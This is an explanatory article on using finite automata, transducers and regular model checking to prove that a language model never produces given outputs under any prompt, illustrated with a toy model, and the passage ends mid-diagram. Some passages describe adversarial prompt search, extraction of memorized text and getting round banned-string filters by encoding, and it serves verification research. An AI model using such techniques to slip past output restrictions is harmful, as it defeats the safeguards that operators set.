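# Can automata-based abstractions give worst-case guarantees over all prompts to a language model?

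## What a guarantee over all prompts is, and the automata it uses

A language model is a program that takes a string of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A guarantee over all prompts is a proof that a given model, run in a given way, can never produce certain outputs, whatever prompt a user gives it. Testing prompts does not yield such a proof, since there is always another prompt to try. Ordinary programs that manipulate strings pose the same problem, and one of the standard tools for verifying them is the finite automaton, a simple machine that can describe infinitely many strings with only a few states. It is far from obvious whether this tool also works for language models.

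### How a language model produces text

The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) give the usual informal definition, in which a language model assigns each finite string over some alphabet a probability distribution over the next symbol. One extra symbol marks the end of the string. In practice the alphabet is the model's vocabulary of tokens, and the string is the prefix, meaning all the tokens before the next one.

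Generation calls this function in a loop. The prefix starts as the prompt. At each step, the software computes the next-token probabilities for the prefix, chooses one token and appends it, until it chooses the end symbol or reaches a length limit. Because output tokens join the prefix, a claim about every step of every run can be stated as a claim about which tokens can follow which prefixes.

Whether a language model can produce a given string depends partly on its decoding rule, which uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer typically turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, as *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes. Softmax takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the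 exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every token has some chance after every prefix. Sampling directly from these probabilities could therefore produce any string, and no output could be ruled out. A decoding rule may make some outputs impossible by excluding unlikely tokens. A token that the rule allows after a given prefix is called admissible there.

### Testing, statistics and proof

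A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. Most are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but someone trying to get a forbidden output might.

Rare prompts also matter because a widely used model receives so many requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. For each query, they study the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that the largest such probability in a sample grows predictably with the size of the sample, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts are useful to a developer, but they extrapolate from queries of the kind already sampled, and a single odd prompt can deviate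 far from the trend.

A statistical guarantee is more formal. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language model systems, describes a procedure in which the tester fixes a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a confidence interval for the true probability of an acceptable response. The standard method is Clopper-Pearson, from 1934. If 1,000 prompts give 1,000 safe responses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9963 to 1. That interval still includes a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures over a billion requests from the same distribution. The guarantee also does not hold if the real prompts come from a different distribution, which is what an attacker would arrange.

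A worst-case guarantee holds for every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of, so one counterexample refutes it. It involves no distribution or rate. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, makes a similar argument for going beyond sampling, because sampling seldom finds the low-probability responses at the tail of a model's output distribution. Its method bounds the probability, over all possible responses, that a response satisfies a property. A guarantee over all prompts must also cover every possible input.

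People settle for less than a guarantee over all prompts for two reasons. The first is scale. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) calls scalability an essential criterion because networks can have millions of parameters, and today's language models have many more. The second is that a proof needs a mathematically exact statement of what must not happen. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier for animals. Nobody can write down precisely which pictures show a dog, and with such a definition there would be little need for the network. "Never gives harmful advice" can't be stated exactly either. Automata are well suited to exact claims such as "never outputs this string".

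### Regular languages and finite automata

In automata theory, a language is a set of strings. Esparza and Blondin (2023), in *Automata Theory*, call a language regular if a regular expression describes it, and they suggest reading the expression as a recipe. For example, (ab)\*c means "write ab zero or more times, then write c", which yields c, abc, ababc and so on.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a machine that recognizes such a set. It consists of

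- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state,
- an alphabet,
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of a state and a letter,
- a set of final states.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string letter by letter, moving from state to state, and accepts the string if it ends in a final state. For example, a DFA with two states, "even" and "odd", can recognize the strings over a and b with an even number of a's. Each a switches the state, each b leaves it unchanged, and "even" is both the initial and the final state. DFAs recognize exactly the regular languages.

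DFAs cannot recognize some quite simple sets of strings. For example, no DFA recognizes the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it would need infinitely many states, one for each possible count. No DFA recognizes the set of properly nested bracket strings, for the same reason. Esparza and Blondin present this limit as a trade-off, since no data structure can represent every infinite set, and the sets that automata can represent are easy to compute with.

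Most of that computation uses two operations. The product of two DFAs runs both machines on the same string at once. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each machine. If the final pairs are those in which both states are final, the product accepts the strings that both machines accept. For example, the product of a two-state machine for "even number of a's" and a two-state machine for "even number of b's" has four states and accepts strings in which both counts are even.

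The emptiness check determines whether a machine accepts any string by searching for a final state reachable from the initial state. For example, it can prove that no string has both an even and an odd number of a's. One machine accepts strings with an even number of a's, and another accepts strings with an odd number. Their product runs both on the same string and accepts only if both do. Each machine starts in its "even" state and switches between "even" and "odd" on every a, so the product can reach only the pairs (even, even) and (odd, odd). Neither pair is final for both machines, so the product accepts nothing, and checking these two pairs is enough to prove the claim for infinitely many strings.

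Esparza and Blondin base program verification on the same step. One automaton describes all the executions of a system, another describes all the sequences of events that would violate a requirement, and the system is correct if the product of the two accepts nothing. Their smallest example is a five-line program with two yes-or-no variables. The program has infinitely many executions because its only loop can run forever, but it has at most 20 configurations, and the check can be done by hand.

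The product of two automata can have as many states as their state counts multiplied together, and a system of n components with m states each can need m^n states. Verification researchers call this the state-explosion problem, and automata with tens of millions of states are not unusual in their work.

A DFA describes a set of strings. A transducer is an automaton that describes a change to strings, and each of its transitions carries a pair of letters, one to read and one to write. For example, a transducer with a single state and the transitions a/a, b/b and k/b copies its input but writes b wherever it reads k, so akk becomes abb. A basic transducer writes exactly as many letters as it reads. A variant can also write without reading, so it can describe adding a letter at the end by copying the whole input and then writing b.

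Transducers are useful because one computation can apply them to a whole regular language, even an infinite one. Esparza and Blondin demonstrate this with the Collatz function, which halves even numbers and sends an odd number n to 3n + 1. They combine a three-state DFA for the multiples of 3, written in binary, with a six-state transducer for the function. The result is an automaton that accepts exactly the values the function takes on multiples of 3.

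### A toy model

The later steps use a small invented model as an example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and k. Tokens a and b are always admissible. Token k is admissible exactly when the prefix contains an a and does not end in k. The model has no end symbol, so the loop may stop after any number of tokens. The prompt may be any string of the three tokens.

The admissible tokens depend only on whether the prefix contains an a and whether its last token is k. These two facts give four states.

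| State | The prefix so far | Admissible next |
|---|---|---|
| N | has no a and does not end in k (or is empty) | a, b |
| Nk | has no a and ends in k | a, b |
| A | has an a and does not end in k | a, b, k |
| Ak | has an a and ends in k | a, b |

The transitions between them look like this:

```
start --> N  --------- k -------->  Nk
          |  <-------- b ---------  |
          |                         |
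          a                         a
          |  +----------------------+
          v  v
          A  --------- k -------->  Ak
             <------ a or b ------

Loops: N on b, Nk on k, A on a and on b, Ak on k.
```

With A as its only final state, this DFA recognizes the prefixes after which k is admissible. On the prefix bka, for instance, it stays in N on b, moves to Nk on k, and then moves to A on a, so k is admissible next. Merging N and Nk would not change the set of prefixes it recognizes, but keeping them separate lets us read both facts from the state.

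Two claims about the toy are true for every prompt:

- It never generates k directly after k.
- It never generates k from a prefix without an a.

Both concern only what the toy generates, so a user may still type the prompt bkk. That prompt leads to Nk, from which the toy can add only a or b.

The product and the emptiness check prove both claims. For the claim about k after k, the product combines the toy's DFA with a two-state DFA that accepts strings ending in k. A violation would be a prefix that both DFAs accept, which would make the pair of A and "ends in k" reachable. The search finds four reachable pairs, and A appears only with "does not end in k". The product therefore accepts no strings, so no prefix of any length violates the claim. For the claim about prefixes without an a, the second DFA accepts strings containing no a, and the pair that would indicate a violation is again unreachable.

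Even for this toy, testing would be less reliable than searching the automaton. A faulty copy of the toy might also make k admissible whenever the prefix begins with one particular string of twenty tokens. There are about 3.5 billion strings of that length over three tokens, so a tester who drew a million long prompts uniformly at random would have roughly one chance in 3,500 of drawing one that begins with that string. An automaton for the faulty copy needs about 25 states, and the same search would quickly reach a forbidden pair, with the path to that pair giving a prompt that triggers the fault.

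### Sound analyses and false alarms

Unlike the toy, a trained transformer doesn't come with an automaton. It is a large collection of numbers, and to get an automaton from it, one must convert it, approximate it, or learn an automaton by querying the model. If the automaton and the model don't match exactly, the direction of the mismatch matters a great deal for the guarantee.

*Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Cousot's informal introduction to a widely used theory of program analysis, explains this with a picture. Each possible execution of a program is a curve, and the erroneous states form a forbidden zone. The program is safe if no curve enters the zone. Testing checks only some of the curves, so it can miss one that does. Abstract interpretation uses a larger region that contains all the curves, and if this region doesn't overlap the zone, the program is safe.

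For a language model, the region is a set of strings. An over-approximation is a set that contains every string the model can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. An analysis is sound if it never declares an output unreachable when the model can produce it, and analyses usually ensure this by computing with an over-approximation. This can cause false alarms, in which the over-approximation contains a forbidden output that the model cannot produce.

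Suppose an analysis of the toy ignores the last token and tracks only whether an a has occurred. It must then treat k as possible after every prefix that contains an a. This over-approximation still proves that the toy never generates k after a prefix without an a. It cannot prove that the toy never generates k right after another k, because it allows the string akk from the prompt a. The toy cannot generate that string, so this is a false alarm.

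An error in the other direction is far worse, because it produces a false guarantee, whereas a false alarm wastes the analyst's time. Someone who had watched a few runs might conclude that k is admissible only right after an a. An analysis built on that rule would "prove" that k never follows b, but the toy can continue ab with k.

Cousot adds that no automatic method for programs in general can be both sound and free of false alarms, because the questions it would have to answer are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly for every program. A more precise analysis removes some of the false alarms but usually takes more computation. Other analyses deliberately discard detail, a step called widening, so that a computation that would otherwise take infinitely many steps finishes. Undecidability is not the obstacle for a language model with a fixed limit on prefix length, because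 it has finitely many prefixes and a machine could in principle check them all. But there are 10^50 prompts of only ten tokens, so in practice an analyst still has to choose between more precision and less computation.

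## Writing the claim down: decoding rule, prompts and forbidden outputs

A claim like "the model never outputs the admin password" is too vague to prove, because its truth depends on the decoding rule, the prompts users can send, what counts as outputting the password, and even the order in which a chip adds numbers. Some choices make the claim false, and others make it true without protecting anyone.

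### Decoding rules and truncated support

Under plain sampling from softmax probabilities, every claim of this kind is false in exact arithmetic. Rounding creates accidental exceptions, but few people would want to base a guarantee on them. Standard software subtracts the highest score from every score before it takes exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so the software never picks a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest.

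Other decoding rules exclude tokens deliberately. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, define the strings that remain. Write C(y) for the set of admissible tokens after the prefix y. A string w₁…w_N is in the truncated support if

- w_{n+1} is in C(w₁…w_n) for every n from 0 to N − 1, and
- the end symbol is in C(w₁…w_N).

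A prompt goes in front of each of these prefixes. A claim that the password never appears should drop the second condition so that it also covers unfinished outputs. Chat software usually shows each token as soon as the model generates it, and a length limit can cut an output off where the model could not have ended it.

The same information can be arranged by token. The guard language of a token t is the set of all prefixes after which t is admissible. In the toy model, the guard language of k consists of the prefixes that contain an a and do not end in k, while the guard languages of a and b contain every string.

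*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) gives the common decoding rules in one notation, and one example is enough to show how they differ. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's probabilities at temperature 1 for the word after "The battle that ensued": "was" 70.3%, "lasted" 9.5%, "between" 6.2%, "left" 4.5%, "would" 3.2% and "seemed" 0.5%. All the scores are divided by the temperature before softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 3, "was" falls to 11.9% and "seemed" rises to 2.3%.

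| Rule | Tokens it admits | At temperature 1 | At temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | the most likely one | was | was |
| Top-k, k = 3 | the k most likely | was, lasted, between | was, lasted, between |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | the smallest set of most likely tokens with total probability at least p | was, lasted, between, left | all six and many more |
| Min-p, 0.1 | all that are at least 0.1 times as likely as the most likely one | was, lasted | at least all six |

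For top-p, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, the first three words add up to 86.0%, so the rule also keeps "left" to get past 90%. At temperature 3, all six words add up to only 34.7%. For min-p, the cut-off is a tenth of 70.3%, or about 7%, and it drops to about 1.2% at temperature 3. A claim about top-p or min-p therefore has to state the temperature, which many services let the customer set. Greedy and top-k need a rule for breaking ties. Li and colleagues also cover the case, which informal descriptions tend to skip, where a fixed probability threshold excludes every token and the sampler takes the most likely one.

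A proof for one decoding rule establishes little about another. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that a memorized text can be very likely under top-k and still be unreachable under greedy decoding. A proof for greedy decoding does give a limit for sampling, but one too weak to guarantee that an output never appears. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, note that an output greedy decoding cannot produce has at most a 50% chance under sampling. If the chance were higher, each of its tokens would have a probability above 50%, and greedy decoding would choose every one of them.

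### Prompts that contain the answer

A guarantee over all prompts must cover "Repeat after me" followed by the forbidden text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave such prompts to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model reproduced both kinds at equal rates, so reproducing a passage was not evidence of memorization. The researchers recount that the first paper on extracting training data from language models disallowed these prompts after its team found no simple change of definition that dealt with them. A guarantee over all prompts cannot exclude them, so if the model can copy the forbidden text on request, the claim is false and no method can prove it.

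Frontier models sometimes fail to copy text exactly. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens until the text was 1,000 tokens long, flipped some tokens at random, and asked three frontier models to copy the result exactly. The models succeeded less often when more of the repetition survived the flips. Wen and colleagues think the models find their place by matching the last few tokens against the input, which fails when many places look alike. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), three frontier models copied between 78% and 99% of random sequences exactly, but only 33% to 56% of passages from contracts.

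These failures give little support to a guarantee. A model that miscopies a text after one prompt may produce it after another, and if outputs are sampled, even a small probability of producing it breaks the guarantee. Most texts that anyone wants to forbid are also short and not very repetitive.

A prompt may also contain only part of the forbidden text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B could plausibly continue *Harry Potter* to the end, nearly word for word, from a short opening prompt using beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step. If the prompt supplies the first half of a forbidden sentence and the model supplies the second, the whole sentence appears in the conversation but not in the output. The claim therefore has to specify whether it covers the output alone or the prompt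 and output together. For example, if a claim forbids ak in the toy model and the model outputs k after the prompt a, this breaks the claim only if it covers the prompt and output together.

One remedy is to allow fewer prompts. If the allowed prompts form a regular language, an automaton for them can be included in the same product as the other automata, and a filter can reject all other prompts before they reach the model. For example, a form field might accept only an order number of two capital letters and eight digits. Users could still enter 67.6 billion different prompts, but they couldn't ask the model to repeat a password.

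Restricting prompts works less well for a chat assistant. The prompts that do not contain a given forbidden text also form a regular language, but a user can spell the text backwards or send it in pieces. Cooper and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which a search program found that the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" made a model output "To be or not to be, that is the question." The restriction would allow this prompt because it contains only the sentence's opening words.

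Developers can also use a fixed system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text. Every possible prefix then begins with the same string, and the set of prefixes is still a regular language. But the user's text remains arbitrary, so the set still includes requests to repeat something. If the system prompt tells the model to refuse these requests, the analyst has to prove that it always does, and redo the proof whenever the system prompt changes.

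### Counting outputs and searching for prompts

Under greedy decoding, most long outputs are unreachable from shorter prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^470 prompts of up to 100 tokens and about 10^940 outputs of 200 tokens. Each prompt leads to exactly one output, so at most one output in 10^470 is reachable. Most outputs are also unreachable under top-k sampling with k = 40. Each prompt then allows at most 40^200, or about 10^320, outputs, so all the prompts together can reach at most about 10^790 of the 10^940.

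The count does not show which outputs are unreachable. The password is probably reachable with a prompt that asks the model to repeat it. The argument also fails once prompts can be as long as the outputs, and current models accept prompts far longer than most texts anyone would want to forbid.

Meyer and colleagues prove a version for soft prompts, which are lists of arbitrary vectors that replace the vectors of actual tokens. Suppose each vector has d coordinates and length at most r, and the model treats values within ε of each other as identical. Then m vectors give at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. The longest output length at which every output could be reachable therefore grows at most in proportion to m. Beyond that length, the upper bound on the share of outputs that are reachable shrinks exponentially. To test this, they froze several models of up to 3 billion parameters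 and optimized a few prompt vectors for each target text. Success stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell sharply, and that length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. The simplest form of the bound allowed lengths about 8 to 20 times those they reached. They also bound the number of outputs over prompts of any length, but only by assuming that all prompts fall into finitely many groups and that the model treats prompts in the same group as identical.

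We can sometimes prove that no prompt will make a model output a given token. The last step of a transformer turns a vector x into a score for each token t by computing w_t · x + b_t, where w_t and b_t are fixed by training. Greedy decoding picks t only if its score beats all the others, which gives one linear inequality in x for every other token. If no x satisfies all of these inequalities, no prompt can make greedy decoding output t. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) tested for this with linear programming, a standard method for such systems. They checked 7 language models and 143 translation models, and found such tokens in 13 of the translation models, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries.

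This guarantee covers all prompts, but it is modest. The check over-approximates by considering every vector x within a fixed range, including vectors that no prompt would produce. Any token that fails the check is therefore unreachable, though some unreachable tokens may also pass.

Searching for prompts can show that an output is reachable. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most likely next one. With three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97% of the time for the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model ranked highest. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made even some of the least likely tokens the most likely, so a low probability is poor evidence that an output is unreachable.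 They also prove a limit on what a prompt can do to one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text. The limit does not cover a whole model, which has many heads in many layers.

No efficient method is likely to settle such questions for every transformer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide, given a transformer, a query and an answer, whether some prompt of limited length, placed before the query, makes greedy decoding return exactly that answer. A prompt that works is easy to check once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time. A guarantee requires showing that no prompt works, and there is usually no similarly short evidence of that to check. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so a particular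 trained model may be easier to analyse.

### Which outputs an automaton can forbid

The automata method requires the forbidden outputs to form a regular language. Many rules about form meet this requirement, such as "every output is a date written as YYYY-MM-DD" or "the output never contains this string". For a banned string of n characters, a DFA with n + 1 states is enough. It tracks how many of the string's first characters match the end of the output so far, and stays in its final state once the whole string has appeared.

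Some simple rules are not regular. If prompts can have any length, "the output never repeats the prompt" is not regular, because a DFA would have to store the whole prompt to compare it with the output.

Nobody can write down a DFA that accepts exactly the harmful answers of up to 200 tokens, for the same reason that nobody can define a dog for Bollig's image classifier. Such a DFA exists if "harmful" has a definite meaning, because every finite set of strings is regular. People can write down a list of banned strings, but it is a rough substitute. A model that provably never outputs the password "tulip47" might still output "t-u-l-i-p-4-7" or the password backwards. The analyst can extend the automaton to cover versions with hyphens and spaces, but a user or model can always use another encoding.

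Banning strings is more useful when the exact text causes the harm, as when another program executes the output. For example, it could be worth proving that an agent never emits a certain tool's name, provided the program accepts only one spelling of it.

### From characters to tokens

People write such rules in characters, but a model produces tokens, and the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. Suppose the vocabulary contains k, e, y, ke, ey and key. The model can write "key" as one token, as ke + y, as k + ey, or as k + e + y. A rule that forbids only the token key would miss the other three.

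The solution is to lift the character automaton to tokens. The states stay the same. For each state and each token, run the automaton through the characters of the token and record where it ends up. For the rule against "key", the states are the part of the word matched so far:

| Matched so far | k | e | y | ke | ey | key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | k | nothing | nothing | ke | nothing | found |
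| k | k | ke | nothing | ke | found | found |
| ke | k | nothing | found | ke | nothing | found |
| found | found | found | found | found | found | found |

All four ways of splitting "key" into tokens take the automaton to the "found" state, and so does any token with "key" inside it, such as "monkey". With GPT-2's vocabulary, this automaton would have 4 × 50,257 transitions, or about 200,000, which a computer can handle easily. Some tokens contain only part of a character, especially in scripts other than Latin, so it is safer to build the first automaton over bytes.

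The software that turns typed text into tokens normally splits a given text in one standard way, so typed prompts produce only a fraction of all possible token sequences. A proof that covers every sequence also covers typed prompts, but the analysis may raise false alarms about splits that no typed text produces. If a service accepts token numbers directly, users can send those splits too.

### The computation behind the scores

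So far the admissible set C(y) has depended only on the prefix y. On real hardware it may also depend on details such as the order in which numbers are added, because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Services that run language models change the order of addition all the time. They process several users' requests together in a batch, and the code on the graphics chip (GPU) splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026). The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens have nearly the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can give different outputs alone and in a batch, even under greedy decoding. The type of GPU and the settings of the matrix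 multiplication can have the same effect, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation. A proof over all prompts would need to rule it out completely, since some prompt may bring two scores arbitrarily close.

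Theorems about transformers also depend on the order of evaluation. The fixed-precision results in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), where every number has the same bounded number of bits, assume one fixed order. A proof in *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on the order. It considers transformers that add from left to right with p-bit numbers and whose attention treats all sufficiently distant tokens alike. Adding the same number repeatedly, with rounding each time, stops changing the total after at most 2^p steps. After a long enough run of one token, another copy therefore leaves all the next-token scores unchanged. Such a model cannot copy a very long run and then stop at the right place, because its scores at the correct stopping point are the same as at the position before it. Under exact addition,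 the length of the run could still affect the scores.

A claim can deal with this by specifying the weights, number format, code and chip. *DiFR* (2025) describes GPU code whose results do not depend on the batch, so that the same model on the same device always gives the same scores. A proof for one such setup does not automatically hold for a provider that runs the same weights on other chips. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, can be harder to specify. In some of them, other users' requests in the batch affect which parts a token goes through, so the output is not a function of the prefix alone, even without rounding.

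The alternative is to prove the claim for every order of evaluation. The analyst bounds how far rounding can move each score and counts a token as admissible if any score within those bounds would admit it. This keeps the analysis sound on any hardware whose rounding errors stay within the bounds, but any token near the cut-off may cause a false alarm.

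## Computing reachable strings with transducers: regular model checking

To prove that a system never reaches a forbidden string, an analyst can compute all the strings it can reach and check that none are forbidden. Regular model checking is a way to do this when the system can reach infinitely many strings. It represents each state of the system as a string, each set of states as a regular language, and one step of the system as a transducer.

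The method comes from hardware and protocol verification. *Symbolic Model Checking with Rich Assertional Languages* (Kesten, Maler and colleagues, 1997) describes work on a bus protocol called Futurebus+. Other researchers had already verified it for many configurations, but Kesten and colleagues analysed larger ones and found a bug. After they fixed it, every configuration they could check was correct, but one too large to check might still have contained another bug.

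### The algorithm

The standard example is a row of identical processes that pass a permission from left to right. Verification researchers call the permission a token, but we call it a baton to avoid confusion with tokens of text. Each state of the row is a string, with 1 for the process that holds the baton and 0 for every other process. For example, 00100 describes five processes, the third of which has the baton. The leftmost process starts with the baton, so the initial set is 10\*, which covers rows of every length.

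In one step, the baton moves one place to the right. This transducer describes the step:

```
start --> P --- 1/0 ---> Q --- 0/1 ---> R

Loops: P on 0/0, R on 0/0.  Final state: R.
```

On 00100, it copies two 0s, writes 0 for the 1, writes 1 for the next 0, and copies the last 0. The result is 00010.

Suppose the claim is that two processes never hold a baton at the same time. The forbidden set contains all strings with at least two 1s. The basic algorithm, which Abdulla, Jonsson and colleagues, in *A Survey of Regular Model Checking*, also take as their starting point, works like this:

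1. Let S be the initial set.
2. Apply the transducer to S and add the resulting strings to S.
3. If this added anything new, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, intersect S with the forbidden set. The claim is true if the intersection is empty.

S is a regular language in every round, so a computer can store it as an automaton and each operation on it finishes. If a violation exists, intersecting S with the forbidden set after every round will find it in finitely many rounds.

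Kesten and colleagues run the search backwards. They start from the forbidden set, repeatedly add every string that can reach it in one step, and then check whether the result contains an initial string. For the claim about two batons, the search stops after one round. The transducer copies only 0s and writes a single 1, so it never produces a string with two 1s. No string leads into the forbidden set, so the claim holds for rows of every length. With the same method, Kesten and colleagues proved that two processes in a similar program can never be in a protected section at once. They also confirmed two safety requirements for the single-bus version of Futurebus+.

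### Infinitely many steps at once

The forward search never stops on this example. After one round, S is 10\* together with 010\*, and the next round adds 0010\*. After n rounds, S contains the rows in which the baton has moved at most n places, and there is always a longer row in which it can move further. Plain iteration stops only if some fixed number of steps is enough to reach every reachable string.

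Acceleration techniques compute the effect of arbitrarily many steps at once. *Regular Model Checking* (Bouajjani, Jonsson and colleagues, 2000) proposed guessing the final set from how S grows and then checking the guess. One step turns 10\* into 010\*, adding a 0 on the left. If every further step adds another 0, the final set should be 0\*10\*.

We can check the guess 0\*10\* by applying the transducer to it, which gives 0\*010\*. Adding the initial set 10\* gives 0\*10\* again. The guess therefore contains every initial string, and no step leads out of it, so it contains every reachable string. No string in it has two 1s, which proves the claim.

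A guess G that passes this test, where G equals the initial set plus everything one step from G, might still contain unreachable strings. Bouajjani and colleagues rule this out for many systems using an earlier result by Fribourg and Olsén, which applies when steps cannot be traced backwards forever. Every string in G is either initial or one step from another string in G, so we can keep tracing backwards within G unless we reach an initial string. If every trace has to end, it ends at an initial string, so the string we started with is reachable. In the baton example, each backward step moves the baton to the left, and the trace ends at the left edge. Bouajjani and colleagues also tried their procedure on several mutual exclusion protocols, including ones by Dijkstra and Lamport, and it found the exact reachable set for all of them.

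Another approach builds a single transducer that covers any number of steps. The transducer for exactly three steps writes 0 for the 1, copies two 0s, and then writes the new 1. It needs three intermediate states to do this. Merging them into one state with a 0/0 loop gives a transducer that moves the baton any distance. Merging states can add moves that the system cannot make, and Abdulla and colleagues survey conditions under which it adds none.

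### What is undecidable

No acceleration technique works for every transducer. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a string can record its whole memory and the position where it is working. Each step changes the string only near that position, so a transducer can carry it out. An algorithm that always decided whether a transducer can reach a forbidden string would therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

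Sometimes the reachable set isn't regular. For example, suppose a transducer adds an a at the front of a string and a b at the end. Applied repeatedly, starting from c, it produces acb, aacbb, aaacbbb and so on. No DFA can check that the numbers of a's and b's match, so this set is not regular.

The size of the automata is also a problem. Abdulla (2021), in a retrospective also titled *Regular Model Checking*, writes that they did not scale beyond small examples, and that much of the later research looked for over-approximations with simpler representations.

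### Text generation as a transducer

To describe text generation this way, we can write each state as the prompt, a separator #, and the output so far. In the toy model, bka#ab means that the user typed bka and the model has generated ab. The model's input is only the prefix bkaab. The separator marks where the output begins, which matters for claims about the output alone.

For a guarantee over all prompts, the initial set contains every string of tokens followed by #. One step can append any token t to u#v, giving u#vt, if the guard language of t contains the prefix uv. An end symbol can count as one more token, after which no token is admissible.

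Most work on regular model checking assumes that each step preserves the length of the string. We could satisfy this by putting blanks after the # and replacing one blank at each step. Abdulla and colleagues explain that this restriction doesn't matter when checking claims that something bad never happens, because every finite run fits into a long enough row of blanks. A transducer that can write a symbol without reading one does not need the blanks.

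**A transducer can carry out the generation step exactly when every guard language is regular.** Both directions have short proofs.

Suppose every guard language is regular. For each token t, we can turn a DFA for its guard language into a transducer that copies its input. The transducer updates the DFA's state on every token and leaves it unchanged on #. It also records whether it has read a #, so that it can reject inputs that don't contain exactly one. At the end of the input, if the DFA is in a final state, the transducer writes t and stops. If the DFA has m states, the transducer needs at most 2m + 1. The vocabulary is finite, so we can combine the transducers for all tokens into one that begins by choosing a token.

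Now suppose that a transducer carries out the step, and let t be a token. We keep only the runs whose output string ends in t. Each step adds exactly one token, so these are the runs that append t. If we ignore what the transducer writes, we get an automaton that accepts the strings u#v for which uv is in the guard language of t. This uses the fact that transducers preserve regularity, which Köcher and Kuske (2025), in *Reachability in Trace-Pushdown Systems*, describe as a step in a classic proof about reachability. If we keep only the accepted strings that end in # and remove the #, we get exactly the guard language of t, so it is regular.

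For example, if a model admits k exactly when the prefix contains more a's than b's, no transducer can perform its generation step. The same limit explains why undecidability no longer arises. A model could simulate a Turing machine by writing out a copy of the machine's memory after every step. But to decide whether a token is admissible, it would have to compare the new copy with the previous one, and a DFA cannot do that because the copies may be arbitrarily long.

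If prefix length is bounded, every guard language is finite and therefore regular, but a DFA that listed all its prefixes could be far too large to store. The guard languages need automata small enough for a computer to handle.

### The toy model again

Plain iteration fails even on the toy model, since every round adds outputs that are one token longer. But we can write down the reachable set directly as an automaton made of two copies of the toy's four-state DFA. The first copy reads the prompt, so it allows every token. The separator leads from each state to its counterpart in the second copy, which is marked with a prime. The second copy reads the output and has transitions only for admissible tokens.

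| State | a | b | k | # |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (start) | A | N | Nk | N′ |
| Nk | A | N | Nk | Nk′ |
| A | A | A | Ak | A′ |
| Ak | A | A | Ak | Ak′ |
| N′ | A′ | N′ | – | – |
| Nk′ | A′ | N′ | – | – |
| A′ | A′ | A′ | Ak′ | – |
| Ak′ | A′ | A′ | – | – |

All four primed states are final, because the toy may stop at any time. On bka#ab, the automaton goes through N, Nk, A, A′, A′ and A′, so this string is reachable. On b#k it gets stuck in N′, so the toy cannot generate k from the prompt b.

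This set passes the test of Bouajjani and colleagues. It contains every initial string, every generation step stays inside it, and every other string in it comes from a shorter string in the set by a single step. Tracing generation backwards removes one output token at a time, so the trace always ends at an initial string. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the reachable strings. The same argument works for any language model, so any set of strings that passes the test is the model's exact reachable set.

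Each of the two claims about the toy has its own automaton for the forbidden strings:

```
k generated directly after k:

start --> L  --- k ---->  K
          |  <-- a, b --  |
          #               #
          |               |
          v               v
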